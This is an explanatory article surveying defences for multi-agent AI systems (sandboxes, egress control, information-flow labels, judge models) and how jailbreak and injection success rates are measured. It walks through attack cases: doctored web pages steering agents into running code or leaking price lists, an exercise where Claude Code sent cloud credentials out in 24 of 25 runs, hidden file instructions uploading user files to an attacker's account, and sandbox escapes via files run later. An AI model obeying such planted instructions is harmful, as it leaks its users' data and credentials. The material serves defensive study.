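# Sandboxing, cross-examination and guard agents as defences for multi-agent AI systems, and how far they reduce jailbreak success

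## What is being defended, and how jailbreak success is counted

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected by software to tools, so that its output can run a program, open a web page or send an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state over several turns and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents, which pass messages, files or memory to one another.

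A purchasing department might use four AI agents. A coordinator receives a request, such as a comparison of copper prices at five suppliers, and breaks it into jobs. A web reader opens the suppliers' pages and summarises them. A coder writes and runs a short script that turns the figures into a table, and a reporter writes up the answer and emails it to whoever asked. Only the web reader reads outside content and only the reporter can send email, but a sentence on a supplier's page can reach the reporter in two or three messages.

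### Three ways to attack the system

Sometimes the attacker is the user. For example, someone with a login asks the purchasing system for a program that steals passwords, and words the request so that the coordinator passes it on and the coder does not refuse. The web pages contain no malicious instructions, and all four agents are running as their developers built them.

The attack can also come from a web page when the user is honest. One supplier's site contains text telling any agent that reads it to send the department's price list to an outside address. The web reader copies the text into its summary, and the coder or the reporter acts on it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In the direct form it is the end user, and in the indirect form it is whoever owns or supplies the material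 that the agent processes. Most work on agents concerns the indirect form.

An attack can also start inside the system, since an attacker may have compromised the web reader before the request arrives. Chu describes how a crafted document, picked up in a routine search, can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and steer an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu treats a compromised agent as a separate danger because its peers trust its messages. In an infectious attack, the message makes each agent that receives it pass it on.

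Language models are easy to mislead like this because they read everything in one stream. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to software that joins the user's request, retrieved pages and other material with no built-in mark of which parts carry authority. An agent with tools acts with its owner's permissions, so a planted sentence can cause a wrong payment as well as a wrong answer.

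A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce or do what its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection means instructions planted in material an agent processes, which the agent then follows. People have confused the two terms for years, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison (2024)). The would-be password thief is attempting a jailbreak, while the supplier with the doctored page is attempting an injection. The injection need not break any safety rule, because the reporter's job is to email tables of prices and the injection only makes it send one to the wrong recipient.

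Jailbreaks and injections overlap when planted text gets an agent to do something its safety rules prohibit. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, counts an injection as a jailbreak only in that case, not when it merely redirects an authorised task. Many studies of multi-agent systems measure injection, so their results provide little evidence about whether a user can persuade the coder to write malware.

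The three defences act on different things. A sandbox, an enforced boundary around running code, limits the effects of an agent's actions. A checking model judges another model's output before it goes any further. Guard agents divide the work of judging answers or messages among several agents. In the purchasing department, a sandbox that stops the coder's script from contacting unknown addresses would keep the price list from leaving by that route, whoever planted the idea, but it would not affect the reporter's email. Chu notes more generally that harm in these systems can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

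### The two rates

Nearly all the evidence for a defence comes down to a pair of fractions:

*Attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal ÷ attacks attempted*

*False-block rate = harmless requests wrongly stopped ÷ all harmless requests*

For a response filter, which checks finished answers, the second fraction counts harmless answers instead of requests.

Neither the attack success rate nor the refusal rate on harmless prompts means much alone. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on two small open models. A filter called Prompt Guard reduced attack success to 0% on both, but it also refused all 250 harmless prompts, so it scored the same as a system that answers nothing.

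The false-block rate depends heavily on which harmless requests a tester picks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested injection detectors on ordinary held-out data and then on harmless prompts about security topics, taken from public collections. One detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 out of 1 on the ordinary data but wrongly flagged about a third of the security prompts. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke mistakes and say that the figure does not estimate the rate in deployment. For a company whose staff ask about security all day, though, it may be more relevant than the score on ordinary data.

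Papers often call the false-block rate the false positive rate, but "false positive" can also mean nearly the opposite kind of error. Mia and colleagues treat a refused unsafe request as a "true positive", so their false positive is a harmless request refused. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of the models that researchers use to score jailbreaks, treats a successful attack as the positive, so a false positive is a harmless answer that the scoring model mistakes for a jailbreak.

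### What counts as reaching the goal

Suppose the doctored page tells the agents to upload the price list. The coder may say that it will, it may write a script that does so, and the file may reach the attacker's server. Papers use "attack success" for any of the three, and a defence can reduce one without changing the others. A sandbox with no outside connections keeps the file from reaching the server, but the coder writes upload scripts as often as before. A filter on the reporter's final answer cannot stop an upload that has already happened.

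Mia and colleagues measured how much such endpoints can differ. They ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks, with and without TRACE, an attack that targets planning. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.00% to 91.49%, but final-answer success went from 13.46% to 11.54%, so by that measure the attack did nothing. The final-answer rates are all multiples of 1/52, which would make the difference a single test case. When the researchers had the model evaluate its own answer, final success fell to 0%, but 93.62% of plans were still unsafe and 79% of the task-related tool interactions were rated unsafe. The 91% may well overstate the danger, since an unsafe plan does no harm if no agent carries it out, but tool calls can have effects that a later refusal doesn't undo.

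Other studies count success at different stages of an attack. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful when the detector lets it through, whatever the model behind the detector then does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the standards institute NIST, counts an attack only if the agent completes the planted task in a simulated workplace. A 10% success rate in one of these studies is therefore hardly comparable with a 10% rate in the other.

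### How large is a reduction?

A defence that lowers attack success from 50% to 8% cuts it by 42 percentage points, meaning it stops 42 attacks per hundred attempted. This is a relative reduction of 84%, because 42 of the 50 attacks that used to succeed now fail.

Marketing tends to quote the larger of the relative and absolute reductions, which is always the relative one when the starting rate is low. In tests by Mia and colleagues, adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut the success rate of plain harmful requests against the model Qwen3.5-4B from 3.67% to 1.01%. That is a relative cut of 72%, not far from the 84% above, but an absolute cut of 2.66 percentage points. In a set of about 200 harmful prompts, roughly seven successes became two. In the same test, the false-block rate rose from 2.40% to 4.80%, or from six harmless prompts to twelve. Whether that was a good trade depends on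 how many harmful and harmless requests the system receives.

### When a model keeps the score

If an attack aims to trigger an action in a simulated office, such as sending an email, a program can often check whether it worked. If the goal is a forbidden answer, researchers mostly use another language model, called the judge, to decide, because people are slow and expensive. The judge makes mistakes that do not cancel out, so they skew the measured success rate.

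Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If *a* is the true success rate, then on average:

*reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures it miscounts as successes) × (1 − a)*

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems can still produce different jailbreak rates for them, even if attackers break both 50% of the time, because the balance between missed successes and miscounted failures can differ. If the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%.

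Judge errors matter more after a defence than before it. A better judge, which recognises 90% of successes and miscounts only 5% of failures as successes, would report a true success rate of 50% as 47.5% and a true rate of 8% as 11.8%. An 84% relative reduction would therefore be measured as 75%. Even with a perfect defence, this judge would report a 5% success rate. Judge errors can also make a defence look better than it is, if the defence changes the style of the answers and the judge then overlooks real successes.

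*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges, all published in 2024, with human labellers, who rated 6,642 answers that four open models had given under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than random guessing. One scored as low as 45% on some answers from Llama-3.1-8B and reached 58% on comparable answers from a larger Gemma model. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In one comparison, the attack that looked strongest was the weakest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. That attack generates very many answers, which gives the judge more chances to err.

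The title is a little harsh, because the labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and a judge that is useless on the doubtful cases may do tolerably on a whole test set. Still, a comparison between two good defences depends on the doubtful cases, so a drop of a few points measured without any human check is weak evidence of an improvement.

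### What the rates mean in ordinary traffic

Suppose the filter that cuts attack success from 50% to 8% also wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but they would look respectable in an abstract. If the purchasing system receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them are attacks, 50 attacks succeed without the filter and 8 succeed with it, so the filter stops 42. It also blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 119 for each attack stopped.

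Nothing about the filter is peculiar here. The ratio comes from the rarity of attacks, as the same filter shows with other mixtures:

| Attacks among 100,000 requests | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 4,995 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 420 | 4,950 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 4,500 | 1.1 |
| 50,000 | 21,000 | 2,500 | 0.1 |

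Test sets resemble the bottom of this table. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then worked out what happens when it falls, using the standard formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real:

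*precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)*

Here π is the share of traffic that is an attack, TPR is the share of attacks the detector flags, and FPR is the share of harmless traffic it flags. One of the paper's detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, so it ranks a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that look suspicious moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the paper's setting, an alarm sends a finished session to an analyst, which is less disruptive than stopping someone's work.

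Precision is closely related to the ratio in the table, but it also counts flagged attacks that would have failed anyway, while the table counts only those that would have succeeded. If the invented filter catches 84% of all attacks, whether or not they would have succeeded, it flags 84 of the 100, and the ratio drops to about 59 harmless requests per flagged attack. This makes the filter look twice as good, although it protects the same number of people.

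Lowering the filter's false-block rate would improve this ratio more than catching more attacks would. Even if the filter stopped all 50 attacks, it would still block about 100 harmless requests for each one. Cutting the false-block rate from 5% to 0.5%, with everything else unchanged, would lower the ratio to 12. A table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same pattern. With 100 attacks in 100,000 interactions, a defence that stops 90 of them and disturbs 1% of harmless traffic causes 999 needless interruptions; at 0.1% it causes 100. The paper recommends keeping such checks for high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the traffic checked. For the purchasing department, that might mean inspecting only emails to addresses outside the company.

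A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high for deployment. *PromptShield* (2025), which introduced an injection detector for low false-alarm settings, doubts that any model provider would be keen to deploy one that wrongly blocks even 3% of harmless use. Agents need a stricter standard because a single task involves many checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors on agents' tool outputs, reports how many attacks each detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, and also counts the tasks with at least one flagged output. If comparing copper prices requires the agents to read 20 tool outputs, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless comparisons will trigger at least one.

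### More than one try

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 8%, that chance is 57% for ten tries and 98% for fifty.

A published success rate may already include the effect of repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such rates count goals met, and that studies differ in how many tries each goal gets. They criticise a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 sampled answers per harmful request, while the old one had a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat. Sampling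 50 answers to each request, with randomness set very high, produced at least one "success" for 83% of them.

Real tries are seldom independent, however. CAISI planted five malicious tasks for an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to encounter, and repeated each attack 25 times. Average success rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25. If the tries had been independent, it would have risen to practically 100%. Such a gap is expected if some situations are easy for the attacker and others nearly hopeless. In the extreme case, an 8% average might consist of 8 situations in 100 where the attack always works and 92 where it never does, and ten tries would still succeed in only 8% of them. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives too high an answer whenever situations differ. For the invented filter, the true success rate after ten identical tries is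 between 8% and 57%. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after each failure, can do better than that.

Low attack success rates have not prevented breaches when many people make many attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

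The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how they reach the system. The department can close a malicious user's account on the purchasing system after the third refused request. But the supplier with the doctored page can rewrite it every night without penalty, and the web reader will load the new version whenever it checks the copper price.

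## Confining agents' code in a sandbox

In the purchasing system, the doctored supplier page does the most harm if its text gets past the web reader to the coder, because the coder can run programs. The coordinator may give the coder a job the attacker chose.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this route on several published multi-agent frameworks in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Malicious content changed which agent the system called next, until an agent that could run code ran the attacker's program. The attacker could run malicious code on the user's device or extract sensitive data from the isolated environment that held it. The attack worked even when individual agents refused to do anything harmful. It requires only that agents act on each other's reports, as agents in a team normally do.

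The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), rebuilt the attack as a set of small demonstrations. In the simplest, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page leads the agent reading it to pass a task to a code-running agent, which carries it out. Neither agent exceeds its permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but the firm gives no success rates for them.

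One defence is to check the messages between agents, but *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks that get past such checks even when advanced models perform them. The designer of a sandbox instead assumes that the coding agent will eventually run hostile code, and decides in advance what that code can reach.

### Files, network, credentials and resources

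The coder's script needs to read a table of copper prices and write a new table, so its sandbox can hold a read-only copy of the prices, an empty folder for the result, and nothing else from the department's computers. Folder access can also be set more finely, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's own agents, lists three options for its desktop assistant: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

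Limits on file access and network access can each stop data theft if the other fails. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested these limits with a malicious tool that tried to steal an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. Without confinement, the tool read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With access to the file also blocked, it could not read the key.

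Egress control restricts which outside addresses a program may contact. The simplest rule is to block them all. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, did this so that the agents could not look up published solutions. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the agents could reach only two servers, one that ran the model and one that tested their answers. The purchasing department's coder could work without any connections, since the web reader has already fetched the prices.

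Agents that need the internet usually get a list of approved addresses. Even if they can only read pages and not upload anything, they can still leak stolen data by including it in the address of a page they request. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every request as a possible leak. Data can also leave through an approved site that accepts uploads, as happened in one breach of a deployed sandbox.

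Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are best left outside the sandbox, since code cannot leak a password that it cannot read. Anthropic's desktop assistant keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store. The sandbox receives a token that works only for that session, has fewer permissions, and can be revoked without affecting the user's login. In the purchasing department, the coder's scripts should not have access to the password to the reporter's mailbox.

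The last set of limits covers processor time, memory and disk space. A runaway program can exhaust these resources without any attacker. In a preliminary run for the vulnerability-reproduction study, the smallest model got into a loop that filled the writable disk. The researchers then capped two temporary storage areas at 8 and 2 gigabytes and made the rest of the system read-only, except the task folder.

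### Containers and virtual machines

These limits depend on the software that enforces them. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Docker containers as the most common way to isolate agents' code. A flaw in Docker or the kernel can let a program escape the container, and Bühler and colleagues list both among the components they have to trust in their own defence.

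A hardened container removes some of the opportunities. The container in *Coding or Cheating?* ran without administrator rights on a host with SELinux, which adds a layer of access rules, and the researchers discarded it after use. Another option is gVisor, which puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the host's kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel does not also gain control of the host's. Virtual machines used to start slowly, but the *Hitchhiker's Guide* mentions a commercial service that boots small ones in under 200 milliseconds. A call to a language model often takes longer than that, so start-up time is a weak reason to choose a plain container for code that strangers may have influenced.

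The agents in a team can share a sandbox or have one each. Sharing lets the code-running agent open files that the web-reading agent has saved, but an attacker's program can open them too. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, the code-running agent creates a web page, the web-reading agent visits it, and the page's text causes the web-reading agent to send it more code, forming a loop. Trail of Bits concludes that sandboxes reduce the risk from running code but leave agents able to manipulate each other through whatever they share.

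A shared network has a similar weakness. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a paper on agents that test other systems' security, describes how a compromised worker could send commands directly to its coordinator on the same network. Running the two in separate sandboxes with no traffic between them closes that route. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that gives every session its own virtual machine and private files, blocks traffic between sessions by default, and destroys the machine when the session ends.

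The purchasing department could sensibly run the web reader and the coder in separate sandboxes, with only the table of figures passing between them. Someone has to build and maintain the channel for that table, and it can still carry a false price or a misleading note.

### Three designs in use

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer, which makes it fairly safe but limits what it can do.

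Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the developer's machine and needs access to their files. At first, it asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless.

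Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but by default it cannot connect to the network. Permission requests fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within those limits. This figure does not measure attacks, so it matters for security mainly if people check the remaining requests more carefully.

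The third product, Claude Cowork, is a desktop assistant for office workers. Anthropic does not expect them to judge whether a shell command is dangerous, so it put the agent in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects. At first the whole agent ran inside, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the assistant could not explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left code execution inside. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the code can reach.

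Confinement can also hinder defenders. Corporate security software that monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour cannot detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

An exercise in February 2026 shows why none of these boundaries should depend on the model's judgement. A researcher at Anthropic, playing the attacker, emailed a colleague a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it in Claude Code. The agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

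The 96% success rate comes from a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such emails work in general. Anthropic's defences inside the model failed because they check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. A rule against contacting unknown addresses would still have stopped the transfer, as would keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

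### What a container stopped in 2024

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Security of AI Agents*, measured the difference between an agent with free run of a computer and the same agent in a container. Their BashAgent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, to turn requests into commands and run them. The researchers assembled 95 harmful tasks of three kinds: reading private data (confidentiality), tampering with data or files (integrity), and tying up the machine so that others cannot use it (availability). Without a container, the results were:

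| Kind of harm | Tasks | Model accepted and wrote an attack | Attack ran successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Integrity | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Availability | 35 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 76 |

The model refused only five tasks, all in the availability group. Another 14 attacks failed when the agent tried to run them, leaving a success rate of 80%. In a suitably configured Docker container, every attack the model generated failed.

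The container reduced damage to the host computer from 80% of tasks to zero, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model accept fewer than 90 of the 95 requests. It would not stop a user from asking the coder to write a password stealer and then copying the text.

The zero result came from testing commands that the model wrote to harm an ordinary computer, and nobody adapted them to break out of a container. He et al. do not give the container's settings or report how much useful work the agent could still do inside it. A container that shared no files and allowed no connections would also have scored zero, but it would have been of little use to a purchasing department.

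### Newer tests

AgentBound, the system behind the SSH-key test, confines the tools that agents use. Many of these tools run as programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. These servers typically have all the permissions of the person who started them. AgentBound runs each one in its own container with only the permissions on a written list, much as a phone app needs permission to use the camera.

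Writing the permission lists is a large part of the work, so Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them from the tools' source code. They asked the developers of 96 tools to check the drafts, but about three-quarters never replied. They report that those who did found 80.9% of the drafts correct, which matches 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. In a separate check of 48 tools, 28 drafts were identical to lists that two of the researchers had written by hand. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would be more likely to break a tool than to expose the computer.

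The researchers then tested AgentBound against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. By their count it blocked nine attacks, including attempts to send data to unapproved addresses and to read files outside the permitted folders. It could not prevent the other five. In one, the description of a clock tool contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The payment tool had permission to make payments, so the attack crossed no boundary. Another exploited a flaw in how a server queried a database it was allowed to use. Two tried only to influence the model, and the last exploited a flaw that did not involve the computer's files, network or other resources.

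The test shows that AgentBound lets through attacks that stay within the permissions the job requires, such as the reporter's email to the wrong recipient. Nine out of 14 is not an estimate of how many attacks it would stop in practice, because the proportion depends on which attacks are in the collections. The researchers also wrote most of the permission lists themselves, or checked them by hand.

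*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which separates information instead of running code behind an operating-system boundary as a usual sandbox does. A permanent agent holds the user's personal details and never deals with outsiders. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the details the task requires and disappears afterwards. Filters check what passes between the two agents and what the temporary agent exchanges with the outside world.

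AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction. Averaged over the four areas, AgentSandbox reduced attack success from 44.35% to 4.34%. The paper's text gives the starting rate as 58.84%, but that is the average share of tasks the undefended agent completed while under attack. Without an attack, task completion fell only slightly, from 83.81% to 82.00%.

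That is a very good trade-off, and better than the alternatives in the same test. Removing the tools that a task did not seem to need cut attack success to 8.90%, but completion fell to 71.24%. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one style of attack and did not adapt it to the defence. Parts of AgentSandbox also rely on language models to decide what information a task needs, so an attacker could try to manipulate those models with crafted text, which would not work on a container's network rules.

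In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compared four popular open-source assistants. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer without a sandbox by default. IronClaw runs individual tools in sandboxes, and NemoClaw puts a whole OpenClaw agent in a container. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers switched it on. They tried 16 attacks up to three times each and monitored the operating system to check what each agent did, rather than relying on what it said it would do. Some attacks did not apply to every assistant.

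| Assistant | Successful attacks on the sandbox's own job | Other successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

Sandboxes made a large difference to the attacks in the first column, which covers attempts to overwrite the assistant's program, change its settings, read its hidden instructions, or find passwords and other secrets. They made much less difference to those in the second column, such as altering logs or reading another tool's data. All four assistants let one user obtain another user's data and sent messages to people they had no reason to contact.

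The assistants keep trusted and untrusted material from different tools in the same context, the text that the model reads before each step. A sandbox around the whole assistant cannot separate the material within that context. Each assistant works alone, but a team of agents that shares one memory would have the same problem.

### The cost in completed tasks

Running code in a sandbox usually adds little delay, and the greater drawback is that it prevents the agent from doing some of its work. AgentBound added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a tool started, and less than a millisecond to each operation after that. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 30% on most queries for IsolateGPT, which isolates the apps an agent uses from one another.

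Kim and colleagues measured that cost in November 2026 with a single agent running on GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. They gave it 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, and the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0. To test security, they planted instructions in 19 variants of the office tasks and assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once it had read them. The security results therefore measure only the protection the boundary provides, not the model's own resistance to the planted instructions.

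The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one, based on settings for Claude Code, protected important configuration files and allowed connections to commonly used sites. The strict one made all files read-only and allowed connections only to sites that distribute software packages. FLOWSH, the researchers' own system, keeps track of where data came from. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the results were:

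| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| FLOWSH | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but it also prevented nearly all of the programming, since an agent can do little at a command line without writing files. The standard sandbox is a more realistic choice. The share of office tasks completed was 17.6 percentage points lower than with the lax sandbox, and only one of the planted attacks succeeded. That attack worked in all three of its runs because it changed a settings file that the sandbox did not protect. The attack percentages are based on 39 to 51 runs each and exclude runs in which the planted text never reached the model.

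FLOWSH starts from the observation that a fixed list of approved addresses cannot be right for every moment. Contacting a supplier's website is harmless before the coder has opened the confidential price list and may not be afterwards. Each file and website therefore has a label that records whether its contents are trusted and who may read them. A command takes on the labels of everything that could have influenced it. In simplified form:

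*label of a command = label of the agent's context ⊔ labels of the files it opened ⊔ labels of the sites it contacted*

The symbol ⊔ means combining labels in the most cautious way. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file, and Bob, Cem and Dina may read another, only Bob and Cem may read something made from both.

In the tests, FLOWSH let a command contact an outside address only if everything behind the command was trusted or the recipient had permission to read all the data involved. A script that had read both a supplier's page and the department's price list would meet neither condition, so it could not contact the supplier. FLOWSH checks such requests before they leave, because nobody can recall data once it is sent. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies or discards them when the command finishes.

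The rule may not stop prompts like the one in Anthropic's exercise, because instructions that a user pastes in count as trusted. If the credentials file were also labelled trusted, FLOWSH would allow the credentials to be sent out. Kim and colleagues point out that an administrator can remove this exception, but that doing so leads to more interruptions and fewer completed tasks.

Even with the exception, FLOWSH often fails on tasks that involve both untrusted and confidential data, such as comparing suppliers' web pages with an internal price list. With no one to approve exceptions, it completed 6 of 27 runs of office tasks of this kind. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data.

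Letting someone approve exceptions recovers much of the loss. With an approver who always decided correctly, FLOWSH completed 88.2% of office tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks, though it took 25% and 34% longer than the lax sandbox. Real approvers are less reliable, as the 93% approval rate for Claude Code suggests, but they would have fewer decisions to make. FLOWSH made 1.2 requests per completed office task, whereas the lax sandbox needed 6.7 to give the same protection. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request the approver saw was the attack itself. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether real people would reject it.

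## Where sandboxes have failed

Several companies have published accounts of how researchers, or the agents themselves, got past a sandbox in a working product or system. Most of these failures came from a wrong assumption about something outside the container or virtual machine, such as an approved address or a server that several sandboxes shared. In those cases, the container or virtual machine itself was not breached.

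### An approved address that accepted uploads

The virtual machine in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, can contact only approved addresses. These must include Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access its models and services, for the product to work. Anthropic describes a leak through this address that an outsider reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

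Anthropic now treats each address on the list as permission to use everything available there, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. This address allowed uploads to anybody's account. The purchasing department would run the same risk if it let the coder contact the file-sharing service that stores its price tables, because the supplier behind the doctored page can open an account there too.

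Leaks like this are hard to spot afterwards because the log shows only a successful, authorised call to a normal destination. Logging the account used for each request would have revealed a stranger's account. Anthropic now routes all API traffic through a small program inside the virtual machine, which forwards only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The check cannot run on Anthropic's servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer.

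### Files that programs outside the sandbox use

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that took effect before the user had answered. In the most direct case, the agent read the project's settings as it started up, and those settings could include a command to run automatically. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's command before agreeing to trust the folder.

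The fix in all three cases was to wait until the user accepts before reading the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a folder or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. A defender could look for programs that start after a folder is opened but before the user answers, because a project should not start any during that time.

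Files can also do harm outside the sandbox after the agent has written them. The security company Pillar tested the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity over several months. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report that the agent hardly ever had to break the sandbox, because it could write something that a program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. In the purchasing system, the coder might save its table as a spreadsheet with a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens the file. The macro would then run on that person's computer, outside the coder's sandbox.

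One vendor replied that the flaws were hard to exploit, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attacks do require a developer to trust a poisoned project, but Pillar answers that developers take that risk every day. That seems right, since trying out other people's code is a large part of the job. The four products come from three companies, so the problem is unlikely to be one team's oversight.

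Pillar's researchers say that what an agent can damage includes anything it can write that the host computer later relies on. On that view, a defender should list the programs that read the agent's folder, make settings and start-up files read-only, and watch for changes to the rest. An alarm on forbidden actions would miss these attacks because the sandbox permits the write and a different program causes the harm later.

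The same mistake can occur inside a web page. ChatGPT shows small interactive pages in a sandboxed frame, which is supposed to keep their code away from the user's account. Willison summarises an attack by Parameter Labs in which the surrounding page accepted messages from the frame without checking where they came from. By combining this with a chain of other weaknesses, an attacker could use a shared link to read the private data of any signed-in user who opened it, or to act on that user's behalf. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward.

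### Faulty filters

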